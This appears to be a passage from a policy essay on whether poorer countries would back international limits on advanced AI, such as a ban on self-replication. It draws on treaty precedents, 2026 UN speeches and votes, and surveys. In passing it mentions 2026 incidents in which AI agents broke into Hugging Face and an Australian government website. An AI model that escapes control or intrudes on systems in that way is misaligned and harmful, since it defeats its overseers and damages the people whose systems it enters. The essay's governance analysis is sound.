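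Trust has been weaker over climate change than over ozone. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but they reached that amount only in 2022. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was on course to miss its target, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Developing countries have had good reason to doubt that rich countries would match their restraint.

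The differences in duties are also out of date. The convention's list of industrialised countries dates from the early 1990s and leaves out China, which now emits more than any other country. The ozone agreement handled this better by defining developing countries partly by their CFC use per person and giving them a fixed period of extra time.

### What decided the outcomes

Visible damage to the ozone layer, the hole over Antarctica, made an agreement possible by moving developed countries to act, but China and India held out. Global warming is also measurable, yet governments still disagree about who should cut emissions. The table compares the conditions that governments faced.

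| | Nuclear ban, 2017 | Ozone, 1990 | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Two cities destroyed, global famine only modelled | Measured ozone loss | Measured warming and damage |
| Cost to countries without the technology or past emissions | Very low, except for allies of nuclear powers | Moderate, as substitutes were becoming available | Low for small islands, high for large developing economies |
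| Payment | None for joining | A fund for the extra costs | Late, and less than developing countries asked for |
| Did the powerful comply? | They never joined | Largely | Unevenly |

What a country would have to give up to comply predicts its position better than its exposure to the danger does. Cuba and Costa Rica could support a nuclear ban without giving up anything they had, but Japan could not. India and the Maldives both have much to fear from climate change, but they disagree most about limits that would slow India's growth. India also took different positions on different dangers, which suggests its choices reflected more than a general attitude to international rules.

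Paying poorer countries to phase out CFCs worked because the costs were limited and rich countries expected to gain more than they paid. Rich countries also needed India and China to take part, since their growing use of CFCs could have undone everyone else's cuts. Countries that could do little damage had a weaker claim to the money, although the ozone agreement paid small countries too.

Trust depends partly on whether everyone accepts the same rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires all 193 members to give up chemical weapons, and its inspectors can visit any of them, including the United States. Syria still used chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it by running a secret weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method partly to protect companies'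 confidential information. AI developers would have the same concern.

These three cases cannot show how often shared danger leads to agreement, because they are famous partly for having produced treaties. Agreement might look less common if the sample included dangers that governments discussed and then ignored. Governments also choose their positions for reasons such as alliances and prestige, and three cases are too few to separate those reasons from the effect of shared danger.

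### Where AI differs

Nobody can measure the danger of losing control of AI the way a weather station measures ozone. Experts still disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible, and the incidents of 2026 did too little damage to settle the question. The state of the evidence is closer to that of the 1970s, when the theory of ozone depletion was disputed, than to that of 1985, when scientists reported the ozone hole.

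Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a few months before scientists found the evidence tying CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole, according to Dialogue Earth. But they could already see the hole, and the damage was slow and reversible. A serious but contained AI accident might affect opinion as the hole did. If the first severe loss of control were permanent, though, governments could not learn from it and negotiate afterwards.

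The nuclear case is more encouraging, because 122 countries voted to ban nuclear weapons even though a global nuclear famine has never happened and scientists dispute how bad it would be. But those countries knew from Hiroshima that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city.

AI also offers wider benefits than nuclear weapons or CFCs. A nuclear warhead is useless to a clinic in Malawi, and a refrigerator cools just as well without CFCs. But the same general ability that makes an AI model useful to a clinic could also make it dangerous. How much this overlap matters depends on what is restricted. A ban on unauthorised self-replication would barely affect a clinic, so it resembles the ban on CFCs, while a cap on training is more like a cap on energy use.

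A cap would also resemble the NPT, because the leaders could keep the models they had already trained. The entrenchment objection is therefore much stronger against a cap than against a ban on self-replication, which would bind everyone equally, as the ban on chemical weapons does.

Compensation would be harder to calculate than it was for ozone. The Multilateral Fund could estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but no one knows what a country would have gained from a model that a cap prevented. The IMF thinks AI could add 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's GDP under favourable conditions. If a cap cost the region only a tenth of that gain, the loss would be about $8 billion a year on an economy of roughly $2 trillion. The ozone fund's first budget was at most $80 million a year, or about $200 million in today's money. Pfluger doubts that the Montreal model can work unless governments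 can define feasible payments and balance them with a threat of sanctions, which they probably could not do for a broad cap on AI.

Cheating on AI limits would also be harder to detect than cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned CFC. Air samples from South Korea and Japan later helped them trace much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no trace in the air, so a country that accepted limits would have to rely on inspections of data centres and chips, most of which are in the United States and China.

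If these precedents hold, countries with no plans to build frontier AI should find it easiest to support strict limits, as the small islands did over climate. Barbados, for example, would give up very little. India is spending public money on its own AI programme, so it has more reason to ask for exemptions, more time and funding, as it did over CFCs. Close American allies such as Japan might hesitate if supporting a limit meant opposing Washington.

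## What do governments and publics outside the frontier countries say?

If the nuclear, ozone and climate precedents hold, countries without frontier labs will probably accept narrow bans on AI readily but ask for money, technology or exemptions when a limit affects their own development. Their speeches, votes and declarations up to December 2026 partly fit that prediction, though these governments seldom mention losing control of AI in them.

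AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the September 2026 General Debate, the annual series of speeches by national leaders at the UN General Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The count does not show what worried them, since it would include both a delegation that wanted cheaper chips and one that feared extinction. According to The Straits Times, Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister, who chaired the debate, said many speakers had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm.

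The leaders' speeches fit his description. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said badly governed AI could deepen inequality, expose critical systems, displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on others. Of these dangers, exposed critical systems come closest to loss of control, but ordinary criminals can attack those systems too.

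UN Secretary-General António Guterres had used stronger language a week earlier, naming runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats" (Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026)). Most leaders of poorer countries whose speeches the international press covered focused on inequality.

### What they told the Security Council

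On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

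Bengio's phrase describes the United States better than Liberia. The United States cannot contain the threat alone because other countries could build dangerous systems, while Liberia could contribute very little even with help. The remark therefore gives both countries a reason to want an agreement, but it leaves open what Liberia should do to bring one about.

The poorer members of the Council mostly raised other concerns. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or just receive rules they had little part in writing. She did not want AI to reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades. As reported, she accepted that AI needs rules but focused on who writes them.

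Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that the world must not allow "the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe". The Free Press Journal (2026) quotes him in a passage on military AI, alongside remarks about drones that choose their own targets. He could have been warning about losing control of AI, but the quote is weak evidence of a Liberian position on misaligned systems.

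Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, also addressed the meeting (Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan's commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026)). That week he called for human control over AI, warned against excluding countries from the technology, pointed to misinformation and cyber-attacks, and backed a Chinese-led initiative for global cooperation on AI (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). He told another audience that AI must not become another part of the arms race (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026)).

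A year earlier, at a broader Council debate on AI under South Korea's presidency, Somalia had warned of "digital colonialism" and Panama had called for a global framework, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Bengio had briefed that debate too, before the incidents of 2026. He told the Council that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small (United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)).

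The table sorts the reported remarks of some latecomer governments. News reports quote only a few sentences of each speech, so an entry in the last column may miss something the speaker said.

| Country and occasion | Main concern | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| DR Congo, Security Council, September 2026 | A voice in the rules, fair economic benefits | Not in the reported remarks |
| Liberia, Security Council, September 2026 | The cost of delay, reported with military AI | Unclear |
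| Pakistan, UN meetings, September 2026 | Exclusion, cyber-attacks, arms race | Asked for human control in general terms |
| Somalia, Security Council, September 2025 | "Digital colonialism" | Not in the reported remarks |
| Panama, Security Council, September 2025 | A global framework | Not in the reported remarks |
| Belize, General Debate, September 2026 | Inequality, jobs, dependence | Only through exposed critical systems |
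| Barbados, Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | Freedom to develop AI, with safeguards | Reported calls to keep frontier models under human control |

Some richer countries other than the United States and China were more direct. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared on 21 September that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right", and promised to put AI controls at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027. Finland and Norway have no frontier developer, and Britain's, the London-based Google DeepMind, belongs to the American company Alphabet. Emphasis therefore differs more between richer and poorer countries than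 between countries with and without frontier labs, although Barbados is an exception.

The two frontier governments appealed to what many delegations already wanted, and gave poorer members little reason to talk about losing control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said concerns about AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", and offered to share the benefits with allies and partners. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said countries should be free to choose the AI that suits them, and criticised major powers that seek "digital hegemony".

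### From September to December

By late November the Council had turned to weapons. In a debate on technology and conflict on 24 November, a Pakistani ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that people must keep control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, and that nobody should use AI to target nuclear command and communications systems. He also wanted all UN members, including developing countries, to help develop important new technologies (Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026)). Guterres also said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)).

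Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so Shah was asking for a limit on his own government as well as its rivals. He linked the limit to a familiar danger, commanders having too little time to decide, so a country could support it without believing in misaligned AI.

Liberia took over the UN Security Council's presidency for December and used it to schedule special debates on the safety of seafarers, drug trafficking in West Africa, and keeping the peace after UN missions leave (allAfrica's *Liberia Leads Security Council in Month That May Decide Next UN Chief*). AI was not among these subjects, nor among the five priorities that its foreign minister, Sara Beysolow Nyanti, presented in October (allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026)).

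Liberia's experience easily explains these choices, so they need not mean that it dismisses the danger from AI. It has the world's largest ship registry by tonnage, its authorities have seized more than $400 million worth of cocaine, and a UN peacekeeping mission left the country only in 2018. On each subject it has experience that other members lack, whereas it would have relied on foreign experts for a debate on frontier AI.

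### What governments have signed and voted for

Governments describe the danger more plainly in written declarations than in speeches. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in England. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because of problems in controlling AI and aligning it with human intent. The signatories included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda.

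The ministerial statement from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further. It named the danger of AI systems evading human oversight, including by replicating and adapting without explicit human approval, which is close to the proposed red line on self-replication. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda endorsed the statement along with richer countries, so governments of low- and middle-income countries have backed a fairly exact description of loss of control.

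These signatures are limited evidence of national views, because neither text was binding and a government could sign without a serious debate at home. The hosts chose whom to invite, and three of Africa's 54 UN members signed at Bletchley. Later hosts moved the emphasis away from safety. The Bletchley meeting was an AI Safety Summit, while France hosted an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

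Groups that poorer countries run themselves have written about issues other than losing control of AI. At a meeting on science and technology in Havana in September 2023, leaders of the Group of 77, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected technological monopolies and asked for technology transfer. A July 2025 statement on governing AI by leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, emphasised national sovereignty, access for developing countries and a central role for the UN. African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Richer countries had least influence over these texts, so the texts are probably a better guide to poorer countries' priorities than the statements from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. But China helped to shape the first two, and it had its own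 reasons to prefer a UN process and a broad right to technology.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, brings both sets of concerns into one process. The General Assembly resolution that created it in August 2025 covers safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight, the gap in AI capacity, human rights and open-source software. Loss of control fits under the first two topics but is not listed separately. The resolution also leaves out military uses, which may partly explain why countries raise those at the Security Council.

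Votes are firmer evidence than speeches because each government has to choose. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against. A year earlier, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. Most of the countries in favour would have given up nothing under the limits, as in the 2017 vote to ban nuclear weapons.

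Neither resolution deals with an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The closest vote to that subject was in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel covers opportunities as well as risks, so a vote for it may reflect interest in either. The result does show that most governments present wanted a source of expertise that no frontier company or government controls.

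### What surveys measure

In several large surveys, people in emerging economies are more hopeful about AI than people in rich countries. Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024 for its *AI Monitor*. The share who thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks was 83% in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, but only 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

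Researchers at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, reached a similar result in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Across all the countries, 70% thought AI needed regulation, so a fairly trusting public can still want AI regulated.

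For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 people in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and Americans separately. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

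The surveys did not include questions about catastrophe. This is the main reason a critic of red lines could not use them to show that people in poorer countries have weighed that danger and decided to accept it. Suppose a woman in Jakarta and a man in Amsterdam both believe that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. She expects it to double her income, while he expects it to raise his by 5% and fill his inbox with spam. If Ipsos asked whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, she might say yes and he might say no, although they agree about the danger.

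To measure a discount on catastrophe, a survey would have to ask two other questions: how likely people think a catastrophe is, and how much they would give up to make it less likely, for example to cut the risk from 2% to 1%. The logarithmic and bounded utility curves imply very different answers to the second question in a poorer country. A good survey might show which curve fits better, although people find small probabilities hard to judge and may say they would pay more than they actually would.

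The survey results also call for caution because online panels in countries such as India and Nigeria reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and who may have the most to gain from AI. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with a pollster's statement whatever it says, so small gaps between countries are unreliable. All three surveys took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face or an Australian government website.

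Optimism doesn't follow wealth closely either. China, which has frontier labs, was the most optimistic of the countries above, while the United States, which also has them, was among the least optimistic. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) used a 2019 poll of 154,195 people in 142 countries, far more countries than the later surveys cover. The poll asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. At least 40% in both North America and Latin America expected mostly harm, compared with 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. Latin Americans were about as worried as much richer North Americans. The results are now seven years old, and many of the people polled had probably never used a product they would have called AI.

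### Is existential risk a Northern concern?

Some critics would say that the gap between Bletchley and Havana is unsurprising, because extinction from AI is a worry of the rich North. Shobhit S. and Sanjay made part of this case when they argued that the emphasis on safety draws attention away from inequality. Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL bundle*, trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a set of ideologies popular in Silicon Valley. They argue that backers of this pursuit use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability, while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

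The criticism contains three claims. One is about the idea's origins, and it is largely right. Researchers in Britain and the United States did most of the early work on existential risk from AI, often with money from technology fortunes. But an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Northern scientists also proposed the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, which proved correct. Origins matter more for the remedies, since people who have never lived with power cuts or a weak state may overlook the burdens a treaty would place on those who do.

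Some researchers and governments in poorer countries share the concern about losing control of AI, so opinion does not divide neatly between North and South. Abungu and colleagues at Kenya's ILINA Program have argued that highly capable AI should matter to the Global South, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Seoul text on systems that replicate without approval. The most prominent person to dismiss the danger has been the president of the United States, who has called AI risks a "hoax".

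The third claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, has been tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that stressed AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

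That is good evidence about newspaper readers in two rich countries, but weak evidence about ministries, which have to divide staff and money as well as concern. A large embassy can send different people to talks on autonomous weapons, AI safety and development finance. A UN mission with five diplomats already has to cover the General Assembly's six main committees, so an extra week on frontier AI takes time from other work. If the ministry at home has only one official who understands AI, that person either drafts a data protection law or prepares for the talks. Governments like these can reasonably fear that frontier AI will crowd out their other priorities.

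Defenders of red lines reply that many measures serve both purposes. Fast incident reporting would have helped Australia after an agent entered its Medicare website, and it would also help against criminals who use AI. Making developers liable for harm would cover biased lending systems as well as escaped agents. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, which would inform governments about current incidents and warn them of worse ones (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). He also listed the concentration of power as a major threat, alongside misuse and loss of control. His concern about concentrated power is consistent with Lula's speech.

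Measures against AI's current harms only partly overlap with measures against losing control of it. Better conditions for the Kenyan workers who rate models' answers would do little to prevent a takeover, for example, and those workers would gain nothing from a ban on AI self-replication. A government with little time has some reason to start with measures that serve both purposes and leave the rest of the work on extinction to countries that have the capacity for it.

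### Three ways to read the record

There are at least three possible explanations for what these governments have said. They may think the risk is negligible or give little weight to the harm. They may fear the risk but rank other needs higher. Or they may lack the means to form a view.

The first explanation has the least support. A government that thought loss of control was fantasy would have had no strong reason to endorse the Seoul statement, although some may have signed out of politeness to the host. Poorer countries also take seriously other catastrophes that they could neither cause nor prevent. Six days after the Council meeting on AI, Liberia's ambassador Brown told a UN meeting on nuclear disarmament that the consequences of failure would reach far beyond the countries that own the weapons (allAfrica's *Liberia Urges Nuclear Powers to Keep Their Promises* (2026)). Liberia has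 no nuclear weapons and does not want any, but it hopes to use nuclear technology for cancer treatment and farming. Its experience with the nuclear treaties shows that a poor country can fear a technology and still ask for access to it. Liberia has said much less about AI, but Brown's speech makes it hard to argue that the country ignores distant disasters in general.

The second explanation fits the governments that have spoken most. Pakistan asked for human control and for inclusion in the same week, and Mia Mottley of Barbados made similar demands together at Bridgetown. The Kigali fund and Liberia's programme for December show where governments put money and time when they choose for themselves. The welfare calculations would also predict these choices for a country that values safety but has urgent uses for its budget.

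Speeches are poor evidence of how governments rank these concerns, however, because diplomats use them to bargain, as India did over the ozone layer. A government that feared loss of control and hoped to be paid for accepting limits would have reason to talk about access to AI. So would a government that meant to free ride, since it could leave the warnings to Finland and Norway. Listeners cannot tell either government from one that truly puts development first.

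The third explanation probably applies to most of the countries that have said little. As the UN Panel found, most governments cannot assess the most capable models, and many take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Pew's figures on awareness suggest that few voters in India or Kenya are pressing their governments on the subject. At the Council, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed evaluation systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit models themselves instead of relying on a few private companies. Both proposals assume that governments cannot do this yet, and the vote for the scientific panel suggests that many would like to.

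If lack of means is the main obstacle, countries' positions should change as they learn more. The rise from five delegations speaking about AI to 128 fits this, since it followed the spread of chatbots and then a summer of well-publicised incidents. But most of the new speakers talked about inequality and power, so more information about AI has not yet led to more speeches about losing control of it.

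Asking governments to support a ban on AI systems that replicate without human approval would distinguish between the explanations better than another debate, because countries such as Kenya and Belize would give up little by agreeing. If a government refused even with no payment or loss of access at stake, there would be good reason to think that it discounts the danger. Support would show only that the government thought the danger serious enough to justify signing.
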